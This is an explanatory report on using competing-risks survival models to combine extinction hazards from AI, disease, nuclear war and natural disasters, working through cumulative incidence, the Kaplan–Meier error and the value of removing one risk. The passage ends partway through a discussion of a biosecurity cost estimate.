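# Competing-risks models of human extinction from several sources

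## How competing risks apply to human extinction

A competing-risks model describes something that can end in several ways but only once. A patient may die of cancer or of a heart attack, and whichever comes first rules out the other. Statisticians developed these models to study human mortality, as part of survival analysis, the study of how long things last. Researchers studying human extinction have borrowed them because advanced AI, nuclear war, disease or a natural disaster could each end humanity, and the first to do so would rule out the others. The models combine these separate dangers into one total risk. They also help with two harder questions: which danger is likely to cause extinction first, and how much humanity gains by reducing one danger while the rest remain.

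### The smallpox problem

The competing-risks method was in use before it had that name. In the eighteenth century, doctors disagreed about inoculation, which meant deliberately giving people a mild case of smallpox to make them immune. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to settle the dispute by calculating what a population would gain if nobody died of smallpox. His memoir was presented to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1760. Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, is an English version with a modern commentary.

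Bernoulli started from a life table by the astronomer Edmund Halley and followed 1,300 newborns. He assumed that each year smallpox infects one in eight of those who have not yet had it and kills one in eight of those it infects. On these assumptions, smallpox kills 98.3 of the 1,300 by age 24. Bernoulli's second table, which leaves out smallpox, has only 79.7 more people alive at that age, because some of those smallpox killed would have died of other causes by then.

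The first two years of the table show why removing smallpox adds fewer survivors than the number of children it kills. Smallpox kills 17.1 infants in the first year, so without it 1,017.1 children reach their first birthday instead of 1,000. Other diseases kill 133 of every 1,000 children in the second year, and children saved from smallpox die of them at the same rate. By the second birthday, smallpox has killed 29.5 children, but without it only 26.8 more would be alive. Every year, more of the children saved from smallpox die of something else.

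Bernoulli put the average life at 26 years 7 months with smallpox and 29 years 9 months without it. Removing smallpox would lengthen the average life by about 2/17, though the disease caused only about 1/13 of deaths. Smallpox mostly killed small children, who had many years to lose. So a cause's share of deaths can overstate or understate the years of life gained by removing it, depending on when it kills and what other risks people face.

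The mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked Bernoulli's memoir within months. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002) point out in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* that Bernoulli's method works only for diseases that leave survivors immune, while d'Alembert found one that works for any cause of death. Extinction models rely on d'Alembert's calculation, which divides the deaths from the disease at each age by the number of people still alive at that age, adds up the resulting rates, and uses the sum to correct the survival curve.

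### Hazards and survival

Let T be the unknown date at which humanity ends. The *hazard rate*, written h(t), is the probability per unit of time that the end comes now, given survival so far. For a very short interval Δ:

h(t) = Pr(t ≤ T < t + Δ, given T ≥ t) / Δ

The condition "given T ≥ t" means that a hazard of 0.001 a year in 2090 applies only to futures in which humanity still exists in 2090.

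The *cumulative hazard*, H(t), is the hazard rate added up over a period (its integral, if the rate varies). The probability of surviving the period, S(t), follows from it:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

The exponential comes from repeated multiplication. In each short interval of length Δ, the survival probability S loses a fraction h(t)Δ of its value, so it is multiplied by 1 − h(t)Δ. As the intervals get shorter, the product of these factors approaches exp(−H).

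The cumulative hazard H is not a probability and can exceed 1. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives an example for an AI catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which need not kill everyone. A hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year and a probability of 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. Conversely, a probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386.

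With several sources of danger, each has a *cause-specific hazard*, h_k(t): the part of the hazard rate that belongs to source k, while all the others are also present. If D stands for the source that actually ends humanity,

h_k(t) = Pr(t ≤ T < t + Δ and D = k, given T ≥ t) / Δ

Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, picture these hazards as forces that pull a patient out of the present state towards one exit or another. Since humanity can leave by only one exit, "AI ends it now" and "nuclear war ends it now" exclude each other, and the probabilities of events that exclude each other add. Hence

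h(t) = h_1(t) + h_2(t) + … and S(t) = exp(−(H_1 + H_2 + …))

This holds even if the sources influence one another.

Over a longer period, the probabilities that people usually quote cannot be added. Suppose that each of two sources, if it were the only one, would end humanity by some date with probability 60%. Adding these gives an impossible 120%, because it counts twice every future in which each source would have ended humanity on its own. The cumulative hazards can be added. Each is 0.916, so the total is 1.83 and the probability of survival is exp(−1.83), or 16%. This equals 0.4 × 0.4, the chance of escaping both. The 60% figure is a *net probability*, which applies to a world with only one source. Converting it into a hazard in this way assumes that the hazard would stay the same with the other source present. The probability that a source ends humanity before any other does, its *cumulative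 incidence*, is smaller.

### Four sources and their borders

The four sources of extinction considered here are AI, biological, nuclear and natural. The AI source covers extinction caused by advanced AI systems themselves, typically after people lose control of them. The biological source is disease, whether it arises in nature or in a laboratory. The nuclear source is nuclear war, including famine if smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight. The natural source includes asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions, the examples given in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022).

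Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) list six hazards instead of four in a risk assessment that the research organisation RAND prepared after Congress passed an act on global catastrophic risk. They separate asteroids and comets from supervolcanoes, and they count rapid and severe climate change as a hazard of its own. In the scheme of four, climate change can enter only as a *risk factor*, a condition that raises the hazard from several sources without itself being the final cause.

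Natural pandemics are hard to classify. The pathogen may come from an animal with no human design in it, but air travel and crowded cities then help it spread, while vaccines and hospitals counter it. A technological society therefore faces a different hazard from the one scattered bands of hunters faced, so natural pandemics belong with disease rather than with asteroids. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* likewise lists them apart from its natural risks. The disease category can be divided further, since cause-specific hazards add. The forecasts used in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, separate natural from engineered pathogens.

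An AI-assisted pandemic is harder to classify. If people release a pathogen that an AI system helped them design, this report counts the extinction as biological and treats AI as a *hazard multiplier*, a factor that raises or lowers the hazard from another source. If an AI system outside human control releases the same pathogen, the report counts the extinction as AI. Other classifications are possible. As long as every possible extinction is assigned to exactly one source, changing the classification moves hazard between sources without changing the total. It does change the apparent benefit of reducing one source, so anyone comparing two estimates of "AI risk" should first check how each classifies engineered pandemics.

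Even a terrible pandemic could leave survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore separates the disaster, some AI-mediated process F, from whether anyone survives it. Q is the probability of avoiding extinction once F has happened, so the extinction hazard is the yearly rate of F multiplied by 1 − Q. For example, a disaster with a rate of 0.003 a year that leaves no survivors in one case out of ten adds 0.0003 a year to the extinction hazard. Dispersed populations and people who depend little on modern infrastructure raise Q, and anyone arguing that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain what would happen to them.

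Some paths to extinction are hard to assign to a single cause. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes AI-driven disruptions that slowly weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes collapse. If that shock were a small nuclear exchange, the outcome could be classified under either nuclear war or AI. Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, notes that extinctions of other animals often have many causes, and suggests that a nuclear war might shrink the human population and a pandemic might then kill the survivors. The model can record such a case under its final cause, but this leaves out most of what led to the extinction.

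### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. *Existential catastrophe* is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Each can happen only once, so a competing-risks model can describe either, but the results differ. For example, a permanent dystopia counts as an exit in a model of existential catastrophe, but in a model of extinction its inhabitants remain at risk from causes such as an asteroid impact.

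The wider notion also requires an assumption about value. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk*, which draws on the philosopher Toby Ord, explains that sources can be ranked by probability alone because existential catastrophes differ little in value compared with the future each one prevents. The entry allows two exceptions. A catastrophe might fill the future with suffering, which would be far worse than extinction. A technology such as AI may also be dangerous mainly in the worlds where it offers the most benefit, in which case ranking by risk alone counts unfairly against it.

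### A running example

The following hazards are invented for illustration. They concern extinction, they stay constant for a century, and each source leaves the others alone.

| Source | Hazard per year | Cumulative hazard over a century |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Biological | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Natural | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| All four | 0.001401 | 0.1401 |

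The probability of surviving the century is exp(−0.1401), or 86.9%, so the total risk of extinction is 13.1%. Taken alone, the four sources would have extinction probabilities of 9.5%, 3.0%, 1.0% and 0.01%. These sum to 13.5%, slightly more than the total risk. The error is small because two catastrophes in one century are unlikely at these rates, but it grows quickly as the hazards rise.

### What medicine has and extinction research lacks

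Bernoulli complained about his data, but he could cite lists for London that recorded 19,745 smallpox deaths among 260,875 deaths in all. No comparable data exist for human extinction, because humanity is a single case and has not gone extinct. An 86.9% chance of survival therefore expresses how likely survival is on the modeller's assumptions, not a proportion counted in a population.

Data do exist on how long smaller political units last. Kemp compiles the lifespans of states in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, and *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) reports a survival analysis of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues. But a state can fall while its people live on under the next one, so the end of a state is a poor proxy for human extinction. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human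 extinction*, use humanity's long record of survival to derive an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. No such record exists for advanced AI. Humans also could not observe a past extinction of their own species, because none would be alive to do so. Several authors hold that this biases estimates of catastrophic risk. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it does not, but grants that there is little evidence for estimating the risk of new kinds of catastrophe.

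More data would not remove every difficulty. Koller and colleagues stress that observed deaths alone cannot show how long people would survive if one cause of death were removed, because the answer depends on how it is removed. Better chemotherapy for lung cancer would not affect heart disease, but a campaign that got people to stop smoking would reduce both. Similarly, a technical method for controlling AI systems might not change the biological hazard, but halting AI development could, because it would withhold help from people who design pathogens and from people who design vaccines.

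Hazards can also change over time. Dietz and Heesterbeek name stationarity, the assumption that rates stay constant, as the basic assumption of Bernoulli's model, and they worry about it even for smallpox. It is much less plausible for dangers that technology creates. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) lets the hazard depend on the level of technology and on what society sacrifices for safety, so that it can rise and later fall. In one variant of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the extinction hazard is ε times the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at 1 and grows exponentially at rate g, the hazard rises linearly and the cumulative hazard grows with the square of time. Humanity's expected remaining lifetime is then √(π/(2εg)), so a fourfold increase in the growth rate halves it. With a constant hazard h, the expected lifetime is 1/h, which is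 714 years in the running example.

The note *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, took up a suggestion to draw a mortality table for the human species. Its author concluded that nobody knows enough to make a sensible one. The choice of curve may well matter more than the evidence used with it. In an abstract, Sepulveda-Jimenez reports using several hazard shapes to estimate the probability of an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, a form of existential catastrophe, within 1,000 years. The central estimates range from about 1% to about 49%, and almost all of that spread comes from the shape.

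## The probability that each source is the one that ends humanity

The total hazard rate determines how likely humanity is to survive a century, but not which source would cause its extinction. The probability that a given source ends humanity before any other does is its *cumulative incidence*, which statisticians also call the crude probability. It depends on the source's own hazard and on how long humanity survives the other sources.

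### From hazards to incidences

Take AI, and a short interval of length Δ that starts at time u. For AI to end humanity in that interval, humanity must first have survived every source up to u, which has probability S(u). AI must then end it during the interval, which has probability h_AI(u)Δ given that survival. Multiplying the two gives S(u)h_AI(u)Δ. Humanity can end in only one interval, so the probabilities for successive intervals add. As the intervals get shorter the sum becomes an integral, and for any source k

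F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h_k(u) du

The S inside the integral is the probability that humanity has survived all the sources up to that time. Raising the nuclear hazard lowers AI's incidence, even if AI's own hazard stays the same, because humanity is less likely to survive long enough for AI to end it.

Medical statisticians do the same calculation with counts of patients. As *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) describes, they first estimate the probability of escaping every kind of event up to each date. They then multiply that probability by the fraction of remaining patients who suffer the event of interest at that date, and add up the products over all dates. The results for each cause of death sum to the overall probability of dying.

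With constant hazards the integral has a simple solution, which Koller and colleagues give for two causes of death:

F_k(t) = (h_k / h) × (1 − S(t))

The probability that a given source is the one that ends humanity by date t is its share of the total hazard multiplied by the total risk by that date. This also holds when hazards rise and fall, provided that each source's share of the total hazard stays fixed.

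In the running example, AI has a hazard of 0.001 a year out of a total of 0.001401, or 71.4%. The total risk of extinction over the century is 13.07%, so the probability that AI ends humanity in that time is 71.4% of 13.07%, or 9.33%. This is the sum of the probabilities for each year, which fall from about 0.1% in the first year to 0.087% in the hundredth, because by then some source has already ended humanity in about 13% of futures.

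The next table gives each source's incidence over the century and its net probability, 1 − exp(−H_k), which is the probability of extinction if that source were the only one. The last two columns give the same quantities with every hazard ten times as high.

| Source | Incidence | Net probability | Incidence, hazards × 10 | Net probability, hazards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.33% | 9.52% | 53.8% | 63.2% |
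| Biological | 2.80% | 2.96% | 16.1% | 25.9% |
| Nuclear | 0.93% | 1.00% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| Natural | 0.009% | 0.010% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Sum | 13.07% | 13.5% | 75.4% | 98.7% |

The incidences sum to the total risk in both cases, whereas adding the net probabilities overstates it. With the higher hazards, the net probabilities sum to 98.7%, which would make extinction look nearly certain even though humanity survives in about a quarter of futures.

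### When the difference matters

With the original hazards, AI's incidence and its net probability differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely, so either number is adequate. With hazards ten times as high, the difference is more than nine percentage points.

The gap between a source's net probability and its incidence depends mainly on the hazards of the other sources. When hazards are constant and fairly small, the net probability exceeds the incidence by a proportion roughly half the other sources' cumulative hazard. For AI in the running example, the others have a cumulative hazard of 0.0401, so the excess is about 2%. For disease, the others include AI and have a cumulative hazard of 0.1101, so the excess is between 5% and 6%. At ten times the hazards, the net probability of biological extinction is 60% higher than its incidence, while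 AI's is less than a fifth higher. Confusing the two quantities therefore causes the largest proportional error for minor sources that compete with a major one.

Multiplying a constant hazard by ten raises the cumulative hazard as much as extending the period from one century to ten, so the last two columns of the table also describe the original hazards over a thousand years. As the period gets longer, every net probability approaches 100%, and the incidences approach the sources' shares of the total hazard: 71.4% for AI, 21.4% for disease, 7.1% for nuclear war and 0.07% for natural disasters. In this model, an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually end humanity if nothing else did first, but the chance that one will is less than one in a thousand.

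For a single century and a total risk of around 10% or less, the two quantities are close enough to use interchangeably. The difference starts to matter when the total risk reaches several tens of percent, or when someone projects present hazards over many centuries.

### The Kaplan–Meier error

Medical researchers often report the net probability when they mean the incidence, usually because they use the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate survival when some patients leave a study early. For each date on which someone has the event of interest, the method calculates the fraction of patients still under observation who do not have it, then multiplies these fractions together. Satagopan and colleagues give the example of 100 breast cancer patients, of whom five die at the end of the first year and ten more at the end of the second. Survival is 95/100 in the first year and 85/95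 in the second, so survival over the two years is the product, 85%.

Patients who drop out are called censored. The method stops counting them from the date they were last seen and assumes that they then face the same risk as those who stay. This assumption is reasonable for someone who moves to another city but wrong for someone who dies of another cause.

Suppose 100 cancer patients enter a study, 50 of them die of heart attacks in the first year, and 10 of the remaining 50 die of cancer in the second. Ten of the 100 patients have died of cancer, so the incidence of cancer death is 10%. A researcher who treats the heart attack deaths as censored will divide 10 by 50 and report 20%. In effect, the researcher has assumed that the 50 patients who died of heart attacks could still die of cancer, at the same rate as those who survived the first year.

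Satagopan and colleagues give an example from a registry of 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that often leads to blood cancer. One patient was alive and free of blood cancer when last seen at 509 months of age, and another died without it at 522 months. The naive method treats the two alike, though only the first could still develop blood cancer. By 498 months, just 11 patients remained under observation. When one of them developed blood cancer, the estimated probability of remaining free of it fell from 41.2% to 37.5%. The drop was this large because the method used those 11 patients to represent everyone who had already left observation, including those who had died.

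The error can produce probabilities that add up to more than 100%. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (Kim, 2024) reanalyses data from 81 patients over 50 who had an intensive form of bone marrow or stem cell transplant. The naive estimate is that, within three years, 58% died of the treatment and 50% relapsed. These add up to 108%, even though the analysis counts only the first outcome for each patient and some patients had neither. The correct figures are 50% for treatment deaths and 30% for relapse. The relapse estimate was much further off because many of the treatment deaths came early, before most relapses happened. The naive method drops those patients from the count and treats them as if they would have relapsed at the same rate as the patients who remained.

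Teixeira, Rodrigues and colleagues (2013), in *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, found that the naive estimate's overstatement grows with time, as the formulas imply. They followed 449 dialysis patients in Porto until the first of four events: an infection of the abdominal lining, death, a transfer to another kind of dialysis, or a kidney transplant. The incidence of infection was 34% after one year, 52% after three and 55% after five. It levelled off because few patients remained who had not already had one of the four events, but the naive estimate kept rising.

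The mistake is common even among people who work with such data professionally. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 recent studies from leading clinical journals and found problems with competing risks in 35, including 24 where the problem was a naive Kaplan–Meier estimate. Only two studies explicitly used the cumulative incidence.

With enough patients, the naive estimate approaches 1 − exp(−H_k). If the causes are independent, this is the net probability, the risk in a world without the other causes, but as Kim points out, independence cannot be tested from the data. Kaplan–Meier analysis cannot be applied to human extinction, but the same error occurs when someone compounds a yearly hazard for AI over a few centuries, as though nothing else could end humanity first, and calls the result the probability that AI will end humanity.

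### Early sources overshadow later ones

With constant hazards, as assumed so far, a source's share of the total extinction risk equals its share of the total hazard. This can fail when hazards change over time. In a hypothetical case, disease has a 90% chance of ending humanity in the 2030s and is harmless afterwards, while AI is harmless in the 2030s and has a 90% chance of ending humanity in the 2040s, if anyone is left. The total risk is 99%. Disease accounts for 90 percentage points of it and AI for only 9, even though each has a cumulative hazard of 2.303, because AI can act only in the 10% of futures in which humanity survives disease. If the dates were reversed, AI would account for 90 points and disease for 9.

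The size of this effect has limits. In the running example with every hazard ten times as high, AI's incidence depends on when its cumulative hazard of 1 falls within the century. If all of it came at the very start, no other source could act first, and AI's incidence would equal its net probability of 63.2%. If all of it came at the very end, AI could end humanity only in the 67% of futures that had survived every other source, and its incidence would be 42.3%. Spreading it evenly gives the 53.8% in the table. The total risk is 75.4% in every case because it depends only on the cumulative hazards, not their order.

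Some forecasters take order into account. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates the chance that a severe engineered pandemic delays transformative artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most human work, beyond 2042. The same reasoning applies to extinction. Forecasts of a severe engineered pandemic in the next couple of decades are mostly below 10%. Some of those pandemics would happen after the AI already exists, which suggests a range of 1% to 3%. Better biotechnology and AI could make pandemics more likely, which suggests 4% to 12%. The final estimate is 5%. It excludes any pandemic released by the advanced AI itself, since the AI would already have arrived. A general pandemic forecast used without this adjustment would include some pandemics that happen after the AI arrives.

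Overshadowing can also make a source look safer than it is. Kim describes patients who received transplants of blood from umbilical cords. Few of them developed chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the body, partly because many had already died of complications such as infection. Those deaths could make cord blood look more protective against the disease than it is. Similarly, if the AI hazard in the running example rose tenfold and the other hazards, including nuclear war's, stayed the same, the incidence of nuclear extinction over the century would fall from 0.93% to 0.62%.

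An early exit can be a good outcome. Some of the dialysis patients in Porto escaped the infection because they got a new kidney. Humanity might likewise reach a state in which a source can no longer threaten it, and any chance of reaching that state early lowers the incidence of later dangers.

### What happens when one source is removed

People often want to know which source is most likely to end humanity so they can decide which one to work on, but a source's incidence does not directly measure the benefit of working on it. If AI's hazard in the running example fell to zero and the other hazards stayed the same, the total risk would fall by 9.14 percentage points, from 13.07% to 3.93%, which is less than AI's incidence of 9.33%.

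The other sources account for the difference. The probability of biological extinction rises from 2.80% to 2.94%, and that of nuclear extinction from 0.93% to 0.98%. Neither source has become more dangerous, but each has more futures in which it could end humanity. Similarly, in Bernoulli's smallpox table, abolishing the disease added fewer survivors than the number of children it had killed, because some of the children spared died of other causes.

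If the sources are independent, AI's three figures can be explained by dividing the possible futures into groups. In 9.14% of futures, AI would end humanity during the century and no other source would. In another 0.19%, AI ends humanity first, but a different source would have done so later in the century. In a further 0.19% or so, a different source ends humanity first, but AI would have done so later in the century. Removing AI prevents extinction by the end of the century only in the first group, so the benefit of removing it is 9.14 percentage points. AI's incidence, 9.33%, is the sum of the first two groups, and its net probability, 9.52%, is the sum of all three.

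The benefit can therefore be calculated without knowing the order of events:

fall in total risk = exp(−H_others) × (1 − exp(−H_k))

Removing source k lowers the total risk by the net probability of k times the probability of surviving every other source. At ten times the hazards, removing AI lowers the total risk by 42.3 percentage points, which is less than the 53.8% probability that AI is the source that ends humanity. The difference of more than 11 points shifts to other sources, and the probability of biological extinction alone rises from 16.1% to 24.7%.

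When the sources act at different times, a source's probability of being the one that ends humanity can differ greatly from how much removing it would reduce the risk. In the example of the two decades, disease accounted for 90 points of risk and AI for 9. Removing either one leaves the other's 90% risk, so the risk of extinction by 2050 falls by 9 points in both cases. Someone who divided effort in proportion to incidence would put ten times as much into disease as into AI for the same reduction in risk by 2050. Removing disease would also guarantee survival through the 2030s, and the value of that extra time is a separate question.

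Reducing one source's hazard without eliminating it also shifts risk onto the other sources. Koller and colleagues imagine a perfectly run trial that lasts until every patient has died, either of lung cancer, with a hazard of 1, or of something else, with a hazard of 0.5. Without treatment, a third die of other causes. One treatment halves only the cancer hazard, which raises that share to a half. Another cuts the cancer hazard by 40% and the other hazard by 20%. The share who die of other causes still rises, from a third to 40%, even though the hazard from those causes is lower at every moment.

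Someone who looked only at the cumulative incidences might conclude that either treatment causes heart attacks. For this reason, Koller and colleagues recommend using cause-specific hazards to judge what a treatment does, and cumulative incidence to tell patients what will probably happen to them. The same advice applies to extinction. If AI safety research succeeded, the probability that humanity eventually dies of a pandemic would rise, but this would not be evidence that the research had made pandemics worse.

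### Which question a published figure answers

A published figure usually takes the form "a 10% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100". Taken literally, this is a cumulative incidence, the probability that AI is the source that ends humanity by that date, allowing for the possibility that another source, such as nuclear war, does so first. It slightly overstates how much removing AI would reduce the risk of extinction.

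The best-known set of such figures concerns existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes the table in Ord's book *The Precipice* as his own judgement of how likely each of several dangers is to cause such a catastrophe within a century. Ord puts AI at about 10% and the total at about one in six. If these are incidences and AI keeps a constant share of the hazard, its net probability is about 10.4%, and removing it would lower the total risk by about 9.6 percentage points. Ord asks readers to treat his numbers as right only to an order of magnitude, so the differences between these three values for AI are too small for it to matter which one he meant.

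It is less clear which probability forecasters have in mind when they answer such questions. Someone who considers how AI might kill everyone, but not whether something else might do so first, will arrive at a net probability. A model also gives a net probability if it multiplies the probabilities of the steps towards an AI catastrophe but has no step for humanity surviving other threats until then.

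Readers of forecasts also switch between the two meanings. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) uses forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which experts and skilled generalist forecasters debated such risks. Clancy wants to know how dangerous engineered pandemics would be if the world otherwise carried on much as it is. He reasons that the forecasts are too low for this purpose because other events might intervene. In his extreme example, a forecaster is sure of a pandemic every year while present conditions last, but sees a 90% chance each year that those conditions end. This forecaster would state a yearly pandemic risk of only 10%. Clancy treats that figure as an incidence and would correct it back to 100%.

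To make the correction, Clancy needs the probability of extinction from everything except engineered pathogens. The experts' median forecasts for 2100 were 6% for extinction from all causes and 1% for extinction from engineered pathogens. He divides the survival probabilities, 94% by 99%, which implies a 5.1% probability of extinction from other causes. Division is correct if the forecasts are net probabilities. If they are incidences, he should have subtracted 1% from 6% to get 5%. He uses both readings within a few pages, but with probabilities this small the two methods give nearly the same result.

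Clancy counts an economic transformation by AI as another way for present conditions to end, and he uses a year of world economic growth above 15% as its sign. Together with extinction from other causes, this implies a 30.1% chance that present conditions end by 2100 under the experts' forecasts, and 3.65% under the generalist forecasters'. If hazards are constant, correcting for these other exits raises a small pandemic probability by about 19% for the experts and about 2% for the generalists. Clancy warns that one year of very fast growth might not amount to a transformation, in which case the experts' correction should be smaller.

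Some of Kim's forecasts concern pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. Extinction would prevent a later pandemic of this kind, but the pandemic would not prevent extinction. Kim calls these semi-competing risks. The incidences of catastrophes that leave survivors need not sum to the chance of at least one occurring, because a single century could contain several.

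## What cutting one source is worth while the others remain

The benefit of removing one danger depends on how dangerous the others are, since humanity still has to survive them. It depends far more on how long the removal lasts and on what humanity faces afterwards.

### Survival to a fixed date

Suppose that only survival to the end of the century counts. In the running example, removing the AI hazard then raises the chance of survival by 9.1 percentage points, which is the net probability of extinction from AI times the chance of surviving all the other sources. If the other sources had a cumulative hazard of 2.0 instead of about 0.04, removing the same AI hazard would add only 1.3 points, because humanity would survive the other sources in just 13.5% of futures and removing the AI hazard would not prevent extinction in the rest.

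A cut of a given size in cumulative hazard is worth the same whichever source it comes from, because survival depends only on the sum of the cumulative hazards. Lowering that sum by d multiplies the survival probability S by exp(d), so the gain is S × (exp(d) − 1), or roughly S × d when d is small. In the running example, abolishing nuclear war and reducing AI's hazard by a tenth each lower the sum by 0.01 and raise survival by 0.87 percentage points. The two projects may differ enormously in cost, which matters when dividing a budget between them.

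The rule changes if people measure their cuts in net probability. If one source has a net probability of 60% and another has 20%, humanity survives both with probability 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Removing the larger source raises the chance of survival to 80%, a gain of 48 points, while removing the smaller raises it to 40%, a gain of 8. Removing the larger source therefore gains six times as much, although its net probability is only three times as large.

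Ord notes in Appendix D of *The Precipice* that this effect is slight when all the risks are small. For example, with net probabilities of 6% and 2%, removing the larger source raises the chance of survival by 5.9 percentage points and removing the smaller raises it by 1.9. The ratio of the gains is 3.1, while the ratio of the probabilities is 3.

The larger a source's net probability, the larger the cut in cumulative hazard needed to lower it by one percentage point. Lowering it from 60% to 59% takes a cut of 0.025, about twice the cut needed to lower it from 20% to 19%.

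### Permanent cuts

A fixed horizon leaves out everything that happens after it. To count the whole future, we can assume that the hazards stay constant forever and that removing a source is permanent. If the total hazard is h per year, humanity's expected survival time is 1/h years, and removing a source with hazard r raises it to 1/(h − r) years.

| Sources removed | Total hazard per year | Expected survival in years |
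|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001401 | 714 |
| Biological | 0.001101 | 908 |
| AI | 0.000401 | 2,494 |
| AI and biological | 0.000101 | 9,901 |
| AI, biological and nuclear | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

Removing disease alone adds 195 years, and removing AI alone adds 1,780. Removing both adds 9,187 years, compared with about 1,975 if the separate gains simply added up. Once AI is no longer a threat, removing disease adds 7,407 years, 38 times as much as it does while AI remains a threat.

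This is *complementarity*: removing one source raises the value of removing another. It holds for any constant hazards. Let a and b be the hazards of two sources and c the combined hazard of all the rest. While the first source is present, removing the second gains

1/(a + c) − 1/(a + b + c) = b / [(a + c)(a + b + c)]

After the first source has gone, removing the second gains

1/c − 1/(b + c) = b / [c(b + c)]

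The two gains have the same numerator, but both factors in the second denominator are smaller, so the second gain is larger. If c were zero, removing the last source would make the expected lifetime infinite.

Even within one source, the later part of a cut is worth more than the earlier part. In the running example, halving AI's hazard adds 396 years, and removing the other half adds another 1,384.

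Cuts to different sources also complement each other over a fixed horizon, but only weakly. Removing AI multiplies the benefit of removing any other source by exp(H_AI), which is 1.105 in the running example, so the value of removing disease rises from 2.6 percentage points of survival to 2.9. The effect is weak because people saved from one source can gain at most the rest of the century. Under permanent cuts they can gain thousands of years, and each further removal raises their chance of surviving through those years.

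The value of removing one source depends on which others have already been removed. In the table, abolishing nuclear war adds 55 years if it comes first and about 990,000 if it comes last, after AI and disease. Removing all three sources adds the same total in any order, and the last removal accounts for nearly all of it. Either figure for nuclear war can be quoted honestly, but both assume that the hazard stays at zero for as long as humanity lasts, which no treaty or vaccine has ever had to achieve.

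### Cuts that last a century

Most policies will not last that long. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people today have some control over the risk in nearby centuries but much less over the risk a thousand centuries from now. He therefore recommends asking how much reducing the risk in one period is worth.

Let r be the probability of extinction in each century, and suppose a policy lowers it by f in this century only. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries, counting this one. The policy raises the chance of surviving this century by f, so it adds f/r centuries to humanity's expected lifetime. In the running example, r is 13.07% and removing AI for a century lowers it by 9.14 percentage points, which adds 0.70 of a century. A year-by-year calculation gives the same gain, with expected lifetime rising from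 714 years to 784. Removing AI permanently added 1,780 years.

Under these assumptions, no policy confined to this century can gain more than one century, since f cannot exceed r. The gain from removing the AI hazard depends little on the general level of danger. Removing it for a century gains 0.71 of a century if every hazard is ten times lower, and 0.56 if every hazard is ten times higher. In a safer world the policy protects a longer future but removes less risk, and the two effects nearly cancel.

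Now suppose instead that anyone who survives this century is safe, and that their future is worth 1,000 centuries like the present one. Removing AI risk for a century still raises the chance of survival by 9.14 percentage points, but the gain is now about 91 centuries. That is 130 times the earlier value, because this case assumes there are no hazards after about 2100, and the policy does not affect those hazards.

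### Thorstad on background risk

Longtermists, who hold that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, often use the second kind of calculation. Thorstad takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people are alive on Earth at any given time for another billion years, the future contains 10^16 lives. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation.

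Thorstad replies that this tiny reduction must be a reduction in the risk over the whole billion years. If the risk is the same in every century, it must be as low as one or two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists put the present risk at 15% or 20%. He says it is a separate mistake to neglect the *background risk*, which is the hazard from all sources other than the one an intervention targets. Those other sources can destroy the future that the intervention was supposed to save. He treats every existential catastrophe as human extinction, so his calculations are comparable with the running example.

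His main test case is a well-known estimate for biosecurity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, calculated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing the risk of extinction from biological weapons and engineered disease. Their formula is

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of the programme, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie put at $250 billion, enough to pay for health systems that meet minimum international standards everywhere for a century. The World Bank expected such systems to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a reduction, R, of only 1% in the extinction risk, because anyone who set out to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical defences. L is the number of life-years lost in an extinction, which is on the order of 10^16 if a population of ten billion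 would otherwise have lasted another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did.

N is the number of extinctions to expect in a century without the programme, and it is very uncertain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated it in three ways:

- They took answers from a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100.
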